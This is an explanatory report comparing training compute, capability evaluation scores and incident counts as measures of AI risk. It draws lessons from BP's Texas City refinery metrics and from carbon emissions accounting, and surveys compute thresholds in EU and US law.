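# Compute, capability scores and incident counts as measures of AI risk

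## What a risk indicator is and how to judge one

A risk indicator is a measurable quantity used to estimate a risk that nobody can measure directly. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure to judge the risk of a stroke. Governments and companies want a similar indicator for artificial intelligence (AI) because they have to decide which systems to test, restrict or release before they know how much damage those systems will do. Climate policy uses greenhouse-gas emissions, but there is no agreed indicator for AI. The three main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's scores on tests of what it can do, and the number of recorded incidents in which AI systems caused or contributed to harm.

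Risk here means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international standards. Some industries quantify risk this way. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Engineers can attempt such figures because they have long records of how parts fail. Koessler and colleagues judged direct estimates of AI risk to be still highly unreliable, which is why people use indicators.

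### The chain from inputs to harm

Harm from AI comes at the end of a chain of events, and each candidate indicator measures a different point in that chain. Email fraud is a simple example.

| Stage | Example | What one can measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A company trains a model on thousands of chips | Training compute |
| Capabilities | The model can write convincing fraudulent emails | Evaluation scores |
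| Deployment and use | The company releases the model, and some of its users are criminals | Exposure: the amount of use in which harm could occur |
| Incidents | A victim reports a fraud, and someone records it | Incident counts |
| Harm | Victims lose money | Losses, injuries, deaths |

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Like emissions, it is a cause-side indicator, because it helps to produce harm and is measured before any harm occurs. Incident counts are an outcome-side indicator, because they record harm, or in some databases near misses, after the event.

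Capability is an effect of training and a possible cause of harm, so evaluation scores fall between compute and incident counts. Testing a model after training captures improvements from better data or methods, which a count of operations misses. But testers usually evaluate a model before its public release, so the score doesn't reflect who will get access, what safeguards the company will add or how well potential victims can defend themselves. For example, a hacking test measures what a model can do under test conditions, but the number of companies that hackers break into with the model's help also depends on the hackers and the companies' security.

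Koessler and colleagues rank the measures in the order this chain implies. They call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that developers can measure easily and forecast early. They consider capabilities a better proxy, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

### Validity, lag and manipulability

Three properties decide how useful an indicator is, and anyone who has been to a dentist has met all of them.

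Validity is how closely an indicator tracks the risk it is meant to measure. Tooth whiteness has low validity as a measure of decay, since teeth can be white with cavities or yellow without them.

Lag is the time between a change in risk and the corresponding change in the indicator. Toothache is a much better sign of decay than a tooth's colour, but it tends to start after the decay has been spreading for months. An indicator that changes before the harm occurs, such as the amount of sugar in someone's diet, has lead time.

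Manipulability is how easily someone can change the indicator without changing the risk. For example, a patient who brushes hard on the morning of a dental appointment can make their teeth look cleaner without undoing any damage from the previous six months.

The sugar example also shows why a measure taken nearer the cause usually gives earlier warning but predicts harm less well. Many people eat sweets, brush well and keep their teeth. With each further step between an indicator and the harm, more factors can affect the outcome. Suppose that each stage in the chain from inputs to harm depends only on the stage before it, in a simple linear way, and that each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two always move in step. Correlations along such a chain multiply. Incidents, one step from harm, then correlate with it at 0.8, capabilities, three steps away,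 at about 0.51, and inputs, four steps away, at about 0.41. The 0.8 is invented, but any figure between 0 and 1 gives the same kind of decline.

This trade-off does not always apply. Where a link in the chain is close to fixed, an upstream measure loses almost nothing. Climate policy benefits from this because each tonne of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same warming. At the other end of the chain, the measure closest to the harm is almost useless if the harmful event is very rare, because the count will be zero nearly every year whether the danger is rising or falling. This problem harmed the oil industry long before anyone proposed regulating AI by compute.

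### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180, according to the final report the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published in 2007.

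BP's Texas City refinery had been getting safer according to the measure its managers watched most closely, the rate of recordable injuries. In July 2004 they told a visiting BP executive that the site had achieved its "best ever" rate. BP's senior refining executives later considered intervening at the refinery, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that they held back because the injury rate had improved. Three workers had died there in 2004, but BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as an injury.

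Injury rates were not a valid measure of explosion risk. Safety engineers separate personal safety, which concerns falls, trips and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous material. Nearly all injuries at a refinery belong to personal safety. Yet the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion and which was led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, found that the company had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety too. Explosions are so rare that in an ordinary year they add nothing to the injury figures. Even a big fire may not change the figures. The CCPS Process Safety Beacon, in *How Do You Measure Process Safety Performance?* (2014), gives plant workers the example of several tons of flammable material leaking and catching fire with nobody nearby, which would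 not affect the injury rate.

BP did have a better indicator, its count of "loss of containment" incidents, in which material escaped from the pipes and vessels that should hold it. Texas City had 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52 percent in two years. Nobody's pay depended on this count. Half of the staff bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate. People at the site were still afraid, and a business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

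The same failure happened on a smaller scale inside the tower. At 1:04 p.m., sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet high. The control-room display showed 7.9 feet, and the reading was falling.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Process safety distinguishes between leading and lagging indicators. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes leading indicators as routine checks on the activities that keep a plant safe, such as whether staff test alarms on schedule. Lagging indicators show that a safeguard has already failed. HSE thought companies relied too heavily on lagging indicators and so discovered weaknesses only after something had gone wrong, when chance often decides whether the result is minor or catastrophic.

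Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, argued that the real fault of BP's injury rate was that it measured the wrong hazard. He pointed out that no airline would treat injuries among its staff as a guide to the safety of its flights. The Baker panel's report comes close to saying that BP should have watched a leading indicator instead of a lagging one, which Hopkins considered a misreading of the case. The injury rate did lag, but so does the main new measure the panel proposed, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

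Hopkins also found that the same event could count towards either a leading or a lagging indicator. If an alarm fails during a scheduled test, the failure counts towards a leading indicator under the HSE guide's formal definition, because a routine check uncovered it. But the guide also describes lagging indicators more broadly, as signs of a failed outcome, and under that description the same failure counts towards a lagging one. He concluded that the label matters little, and that the events need to happen often enough over the period in question to give a meaningful rate.

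Statistics support his view. Suppose a plant has a major explosion once in 50 years on average, and neglect doubles the risk to once in 25. The chance of getting through a year without an explosion drops from about 98 percent to about 96 percent, so the annual count will almost certainly be zero both before and after the change. Leaks are common enough for a change to show. If they occur independently, chance typically moves a yearly count of 400 by about 20 in either direction, whereas the Texas City count rose by 208.

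Events become rarer as the count covers fewer sites, which Hopkins called a zoom effect. A whole industry has enough deaths each year for a regulator to follow the trend, but a single site may go many years without one, so its managers must count something more common. Hopkins's rule was to move back from the harm along the chain of causes only as far as needed to find events frequent enough to count. Chinese coal mines had enough deaths to count directly, well over 10,000 a year by his figures. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate did not change, nobody should believe that safety had improved.

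Under this rule, the right indicator of AI risk depends on the harm. Fraud and traffic collisions are common enough to count directly. A catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate, so anyone tracking its likelihood has to measure something earlier in the causal chain, such as near misses, capabilities or inputs, and accept the loss of validity. Hopkins added a caution that also applies to AI: a strange, one-off warning sign may be useless as a statistic but still require action. Before the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, staff saw an unusual drop in temperature, but nobody treated it as a warning.

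Measures of activity can also look good when the activity is done badly. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported no overdue equipment inspections from 2000 to 2004, but consultants to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel visited and found several deficiencies in how the site set its inspection intervals and tracked its inspections. Hopkins warned that once rewards depend on an indicator, people start managing the measure instead of the danger, and that activity counts are especially exposed to this. He thought a manager could shorten a training course to put more people through it and still feel honest, whereas understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

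Failure counts may be less reliable than that last point implies, because fear and indifference can lower a count without anyone setting out to falsify it. In the years before the explosion, the vent stack at Texas City released flammable material in eight serious incidents. The CSB found that three of them were not in any BP database and that the company had investigated only two as safety incidents. The site's business plan listed as a key risk that staff were not reporting everything because they feared the consequences.

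### What a common currency does

Even a valid indicator may be hard to use outside the place that produced it. At the end of 2005, BP's Toledo refinery reported 1,803 overdue checks on its pipes, and its Carson refinery reported about 360. Toledo counted individual points on the pipes, while Carson counted entire piping systems, each with many such points, so nobody could add the two figures or tell from them which refinery was further behind. American refiners had no industry standard for process-safety indicators until 2010, when they adopted one with four tiers, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

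A common currency, such as the tonne of carbon dioxide, solves this kind of problem by providing one unit in which risks from different sources can be added, compared, capped and traded. Adding the risks gives a total, and comparing them shows which source contributes most and where a given sum spent on prevention would achieve most. A cap lets a government limit the total without writing a separate rule for every source. Trading lets one party exceed its share if another stays below its own by the same amount, so that reductions happen where they cost least.

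Trading places the strictest requirement on the unit, because one unit from any source has to carry the same risk as one unit from any other. Otherwise, a swap that leaves the total unchanged can still make everyone less safe. If BP had scored a leak and a sprained ankle as one point each, Texas City could have offset its 208 extra leaks with 208 fewer sprains.

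## Why emissions work as a measure of climate risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide nearly meets the requirement for a tradable unit, because every tonne adds about the same amount to global temperature. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the added carbon dioxide traps heat, the heat raises the temperature, and the higher temperature causes damage. Physics and chemistry govern the first three steps. The damage also depends on where people live, how much money they have and how well they prepare.

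### From emissions to temperature

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual update on the state of the climate, estimates that people emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Nearly 39 billion came from fossil fuels and industry, give or take about 8 percent. Forest clearance and other changes in land use added about 4 billion, give or take 70 percent, and ageing cement reabsorbed a little under 1 billion.

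The total also depends on a convention about which carbon removals count as human. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes trees grow faster. Governments count the carbon absorbed by that growth as a human removal if it happens on managed land, whereas Forster and colleagues count it as natural. This is the main reason why national inventories show land use absorbing a net 3.8 billion tonnes a year over the past decade, while Forster and colleagues show it releasing a net 5 billion.

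*Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, reports that land and ocean together take up about 56 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit, a share that has hardly changed in six decades. It is part of the 2021 Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The rest of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, where its concentration had reached 425.6 parts per million by 2025, up from about 280 before industrialisation. The 15.6 parts per million added since 2019 weigh about 120 billion tonnes, roughly half of what people emitted over those six years.

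Carbon dioxide traps part of the heat the Earth would otherwise lose to space. Scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide added since 1750 contributes 2.37 watts per square metre, about the power a small LED bulb uses.

About 90 percent of the heat that builds up goes into the ocean, which slows surface warming. In 2025 the surface was 1.39 °C warmer than its 1850–1900 average. Forster and colleagues attribute 1.37 °C of warming to human activity, including the effects of other gases and air pollution as well as carbon dioxide.

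### A nearly straight line

Each of these links has its own complications, but Allan and colleagues report that the combined result is a near-linear relationship between the total carbon dioxide people have emitted and the warming it has caused. Their best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent.

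The arithmetic for a single year is short. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year:

40 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 °C = 0.018 °C

The likely range is about 0.011 to 0.025 °C. Ten such years add about 0.18 °C to the warming caused by earlier emissions.

It isn't obvious why the line should be straight. The warming from one more tonne is the product of three quantities:

warming per tonne = (rise in concentration per tonne) × (heat trapped per unit of concentration) × (warming per unit of heat trapped)

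Each added part per million of carbon dioxide traps less extra heat as the concentration rises, because trapped heat depends on the logarithm of the concentration. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million traps as much extra heat as going from 560 to 1,120, so one more part per million has half the effect at 560 that it had at 280. If nothing else changed, the line relating warming to total emissions would flatten.

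But the other two quantities rise. Land and ocean absorb a smaller share of each new tonne as emissions accumulate, so more of it stays in the air. The ocean also becomes less able to draw heat away from the surface. For the line to be as steep at 560 parts per million as at 280, these two changes together must double what the warming per tonne would otherwise be, and in climate models they nearly do.

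The IPCC's *Global Carbon and Other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, a chapter of the same assessment, attributes much of this cancellation to the ocean, which takes up heat and carbon through related processes. Climate scientists still dispute that explanation, but they have much less doubt about the linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming, which appears in both simple equations and detailed simulations of the whole Earth system.

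### Four properties of a tonne

Emissions can indicate climate risk because a tonne of emissions has four convenient properties. Any unit used to measure AI risk, such as a unit of training compute, would need equivalent properties.

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a power station in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car in Peru, because the gas stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it around the globe. A regulator who cares about global temperature can therefore ignore who emitted it and where. Sulphur pollution, which cools the climate, stays in the air only briefly, and its concentration varies so much from place to place that monitoring networks are too sparse to produce a global average.

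Warming is also roughly proportional to total emissions, so the contributions of different countries can be added together. Two countries that would each cause 0.1 °C of warming alone cause 0.2 °C together, half each. If warming grew with the square of emissions, they would cause 0.4 °C together and could dispute who was responsible for the extra 0.2 °C. The same total emitted over 30 or 50 years eventually leads to about the same warming, though the IPCC expects this not to hold at very high or very low rates of emission.

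Because tonnes add up, researchers can convert a temperature limit into a limit on emissions, as Forster and colleagues do for 1.5 °C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and they expect other gases and cleaner air to add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. People had already emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025, and effects such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 billion. After rounding, about 130 billion tonnes remain for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or three years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

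The conversion factor is also stable. The IPCC has high confidence that it stays constant until total emissions reach at least 5,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. People have emitted about 2,640 billion tonnes since 1850, so at the current rate the world would take nearly 70 years to reach that total. There is much less evidence about what would happen if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. The IPCC has low confidence that the same factor would then predict temperature over periods longer than half a century.

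Scientists' estimates of the factor have also changed little. The IPCC's likely range, converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide, was about 0.22 to 0.68 °C in 2013 and 0.27 to 0.63 °C in 2021. Forster and colleagues still use 0.45 °C. The figure may still rise. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, weighted 37 climate models by how well they matched observed temperatures, and got a higher average and a smaller spread than the IPCC's. But their analysis covers only 2016 to 2024, a short period for distinguishing good models from those that matched by chance.

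The top of the range is more than twice the bottom, but the true factor, whatever it is, is the same for every tonne. If it is 0.63 instead of 0.45, the world can emit fewer tonnes, while a tonne saved in one country still offsets a tonne emitted in another. The uncertainty therefore doesn't affect comparison or trading, but it greatly affects the size of the cap. The remaining budget for 1.5 °C is 480 billion tonnes for a 10 percent chance of staying within that limit, and 10 billion for a 90 percent chance.

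Finally, measured temperature provides a check that doesn't rely on emissions figures. The 2,640 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted so far should have caused about 1.19 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.71 to 1.66 °C. Carbon dioxide accounts for 2.37 of the net 3.10 watts per square metre of heating from human activity. If it also caused that share of the 1.37 °C of human-caused warming, it has contributed about 1.05 °C, well inside the range. This test is crude, partly because the cooling effect of air pollution is hard to quantify and partly because scientists used past warming to help estimate the factor that converts emissions to warming. Still, it would have revealed a threefold error in that factor by now.

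Changes in emissions take a long time to show up in global temperature. Temperature fell by 0.12 °C between 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of almost seven years of warming from carbon dioxide, although emissions stayed much the same. Natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, easily hide the effect of a year's emissions. When the COVID-19 pandemic cut emissions in 2020, scientists could not detect any effect on temperature, or even on the growth of carbon dioxide in the air. Allan and colleagues expect that even the difference between a low-emission and a high-emission future would take around 20 years to emerge clearly in global temperature. Measuring emissions is so valuable because it lets people judge whether a policy is working without waiting two decades for the temperature record.

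### Where the physics stops

Warming varies by place, so the global average temperature doesn't show how much a particular place has warmed. Over 2016–2025, the land was 1.81 °C warmer than in 1850–1900 and the ocean surface 1.03 °C warmer. Hazards also vary by region. Extreme sea levels, for example, are a great concern in a low-lying port but not in a mountain village. Allan and colleagues project that by 2100, extreme sea levels that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of the places with tide gauges.

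The damage from a given hazard depends on how many people it reaches and how well protected they are. A heatwave that is a nuisance to an office worker with air conditioning can kill a labourer in a field. A city that can afford a sea wall may stay dry in a storm that floods a poorer city down the coast. Even if emissions don't change, the damage per degree of warming falls if the poorer city later builds a wall and rises if more people move to the shore.

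Most of the properties that make a tonne of carbon dioxide a good measure of warming do not hold for damage. The harm from a tenth of a degree differs between places and changes over time. Harm may also not rise in proportion to warming. Rare, severe outcomes such as the collapse of an ice sheet become more likely as the planet warms, so one further tenth of a degree could do far more harm than the last. Some damage also continues after the temperature has stopped rising. Even if people removed enough carbon dioxide to cool the planet, sea level would take centuries to millennia to fall again. Damage also can't be measured as directly as temperature, because the cost of a flood depends on what people had built on the flood plain as well as the height of the water.

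Emissions remain useful as a measure because more carbon dioxide means more warming, which makes most of the serious hazards worse. Governments that want a cap can agree on a temperature limit, as they did in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and let scientists convert it into tonnes. The choice of limit is a political judgement about how much damage to accept. A government that wants to charge emitters for the harm they cause still has to estimate the damage per tonne.

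### The indicators climate scientists track

Emissions are a good cause-side indicator, but climate scientists don't rely on them alone. Forster and colleagues track twelve sets of indicators, from emissions to sea level. The table shows some of them by their place in the chain.

| Stage | Indicator | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 | About 42 billion tonnes |
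| Concentration | Carbon dioxide in the air in 2025 | 425.6 parts per million |
| Trapped heat | Forcing from carbon dioxide since 1750 | 2.37 watts per square metre |
| Trapped heat | Rate at which the planet gains energy, 2013–2025 | 1.12 watts per square metre |
| Temperature | Surface warming in 2025 since 1850–1900 | 1.39 °C |
| Hazards | Days of marine heatwave a year, 2016–2025 | 58, up from 36 in 2007–2016 |
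| Hazards | Rise in sea level since 1901 | About 23 centimetres |

None of the twelve indicators counts deaths or financial losses. Forster and colleagues stop at physical hazards and leave health effects to other projects, such as the Lancet Countdown, which uses their temperature figures.

The later indicators capture effects on warming that a count of carbon dioxide misses. Human activity now warms the planet by 0.27 °C per decade, and carbon dioxide at current rates accounts for about 0.19 °C of that. Cleaner air accounts for part of the rest. Sulphur pollution from ships fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020, after new limits on the sulphur in their fuel. This removed some of the cooling that had masked the effect of greenhouse gases. Forster and colleagues find that falling air pollution has been the main reason human-caused warming has sped up since the 2000s.

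Because scientists measure several indicators along the chain, they can also notice when a link isn't behaving as expected. The planet gained energy about 40 percent faster in 2013–2025 than in 2006–2018, a bigger increase than Forster and colleagues expected from the change in forcing. Their possible explanations are errors in the observations, a larger effect from cleaner air, changes in clouds, and a climate more sensitive than scientists had thought. If the climate is more sensitive, each tonne emitted causes more warming than the current factor implies. Scientists couldn't have learned that from emissions totals alone. Some of the satellites and ocean instruments that measure the energy gain may soon lose their funding.

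## Training compute as a cause-side measure

Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide, because it measures a cause of risk in a unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), that is the same in every data centre. Anyone who knows a language model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on can estimate its training compute with simple arithmetic.

### Counting the operations

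A language model consists of numbers called parameters. It learns by predicting the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of a word. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which compute grows in proportion to parameters times data. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs:

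6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The small raised number is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10²⁵ is ten times 10²⁴. Some newer models use a design called a mixture of experts, which processes each token with only a fraction of the model's parameters. For these models, only the parameters in use count toward training compute.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in a week would take about 33,000 of these chips at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 of them would finish in a little over eight weeks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues,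 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large mismatch would suggest that one of them is wrong.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it with more targeted methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from). The US executive order of 2023 left synthetic data out, according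 to the research institute Epoch AI. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating that data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent, and that developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a great burden. They also think the details of what is counted matter little while training compute grows about fourfold a year. The 1 percent figure is outdated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

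### Thresholds in law

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much as the model before. Legislators set their compute thresholds near the top of that range or just above it. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, surveys the main rules.

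| Rule | Training compute | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In effect since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Above 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | In effect since January 2026 |
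| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ and $100 million in compute costs, or a model distilled from one that meets both tests | Safety and reporting duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology | Above 10²⁵, or above 10²⁴ using mainly biological sequence data | Ban on certain investments | In effect since January 2025 |
| Same Treasury rule | Above 10²³ | Duty to notify the Treasury of certain investments | In effect since January 2025 |
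| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶, or above 10²³ using mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Arizona bill HB 4098 | Same criteria as New York | Similar duties | Proposed |

GPT-4's training compute is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The 70-billion-parameter example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is a little below the EU's threshold and far below California's. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn found that neither the EU nor US regulators had explained why they chose their numbers.

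The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if their capabilities warrant it. California's law requires a state agency to review its definition by January 2027.

Every threshold in the table applies to training compute. A trained model also uses compute each time it answers a question, which is called inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The training compute used to determine a company's legal duties is the same whether its model works on a problem for a minute or a week.

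### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the strongest case for these thresholds, and much of it concerns timing. Training compute is known before the model exists, because a company about to rent thousands of chips for months has to plan how many operations it is paying for, whereas test scores require a finished model and incidents can be counted only after someone has been harmed. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that a model will cross a threshold. A government could therefore require tight security during training, when someone might already want to steal the model.

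Compute is also hard to fake downwards. A developer who wants a lower test score might be able to get one without making the model much less useful. A developer who wants a lower compute figure has to train a smaller model or use less data, and with the same methods that produces a worse model. (Better methods are another matter.)

In principle, outsiders can check a training compute figure. A cloud company already knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report that without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Researchers have also built software that distinguishes AI training from other computing work with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has systematically tested that software against customers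 who disguise their work. Ansari also found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical check; regulators have relied on the numbers companies give them.

Finally, a high threshold spares small developers, such as university departments, which are unlikely to spend enough on compute to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶, using a price assumption they called optimistic.

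None of this would matter if compute had nothing to do with risk. Heim and Koessler's evidence that it does begins with scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as developers scale up. For a model with plenty of data, the usual form is:

loss = irreducible loss + (constant ÷ parameters)^exponent

If the exponent were 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve the part of the loss that training can remove. Similar formulas hold for data and compute, and they fit well. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which loss clearly falls as training runs get larger.

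Heim and Koessler argue that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. People will also rely on more capable models more, so failures will be more serious. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these correlations is imperfect and that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend using it because every better proxy is harder to measure and available only later.

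### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that training compute is too crude a proxy for risk to build rules on. She pointed out that no model in use at the time met the US order's threshold, so the order rested on a belief about what future models would do, while the harms of existing models got less attention. Hooker concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

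Arithmetic in GPT-3 is an example of the prediction problem. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. They may well be right, but all-or-nothing marking is appropriate for many dangerous tasks. A regulator could not have predicted from a smooth curve of falling loss when the models would start to get sums right.

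Hooker later collected cases of small models that beat much larger ones. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports two of them: Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. These examples don't show that the smaller models used less compute, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. By the formula above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 670 billion.

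The small models in both pairs are also newer than the large ones. This partly reconciles Hooker's view with that of critics. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, for example, replied that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Ranking models by compute may put the most capable ones near the top within any one year, but the ranking becomes unreliable across several years because methods improve.

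### How closely scores follow compute

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, used Epoch AI data to compare models' estimated training compute with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did no better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase but varied much more around the trend.

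Training compute is related to scores on the science test, which gives some idea of what the legal thresholds mean. The EU's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which corresponds to about 12 points on the test.

This relationship makes compute awkward to use as a unit of risk, though. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9 × 10²⁴ extra operations and gains 12 points. The next 12 points take 9 × 10²⁵, so each operation adds a tenth as much to the score. Operations also don't add up across models the way tonnes add up across countries. Ten models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each use as much compute in total as one trained with 10²⁵, but on this trend none of them would match its score.

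The slope also has two weaknesses as evidence. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the methods may account for some of the 12 points. Denain found, for instance, that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperformed older ones with the same compute. The trend is also least certain for the models regulators care about most, because the data leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1. Their developers had not published enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

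A model's capabilities also depend on its training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on a given task follows a simple function of compute, but only for a fixed mix of data and only above a minimum amount of compute that differs by task. When the researchers trained models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, scores on general questions still improved with scale, but scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance. A regulator worried about hacking would learn little from such a model's compute total. Erben and colleagues reach a similar view from other studies, finding that compute gives some guide to average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. This limits its use as a measure of risk, because dangerous capabilities tend to involve single tasks.

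### Gains that the count misses

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that capability could rise a lot with little extra training compute. OpenAI had given the model extra reinforcement learning to make it reason through problems step by step, and the model spent longer on each answer. Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on MATH Level 5, compared with 50 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

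At 12 points per tenfold increase, 10 percent more compute should have added half a point on the science test. The actual gain was 29 points, which on the same trend would have needed about 260 times as much compute. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning training, because science and mathematics questions suit step-by-step work. In their work on algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that equates the whole shift to reasoning models with a tenfold gain in pre-training compute. Even that gain equals the gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

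*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) suggests that giving reinforcement learning operations a fixed higher weight would not repair the count. In its experiments, the share of problems a model solved followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the model approached a ceiling. The same 10²³ operations could therefore improve a model greatly or hardly at all, depending on where on the curve it started. By Epoch AI's figures, compute for reasoning training was also growing tenfold every three to five months when pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the poorly understood part of the total was becoming the larger part.

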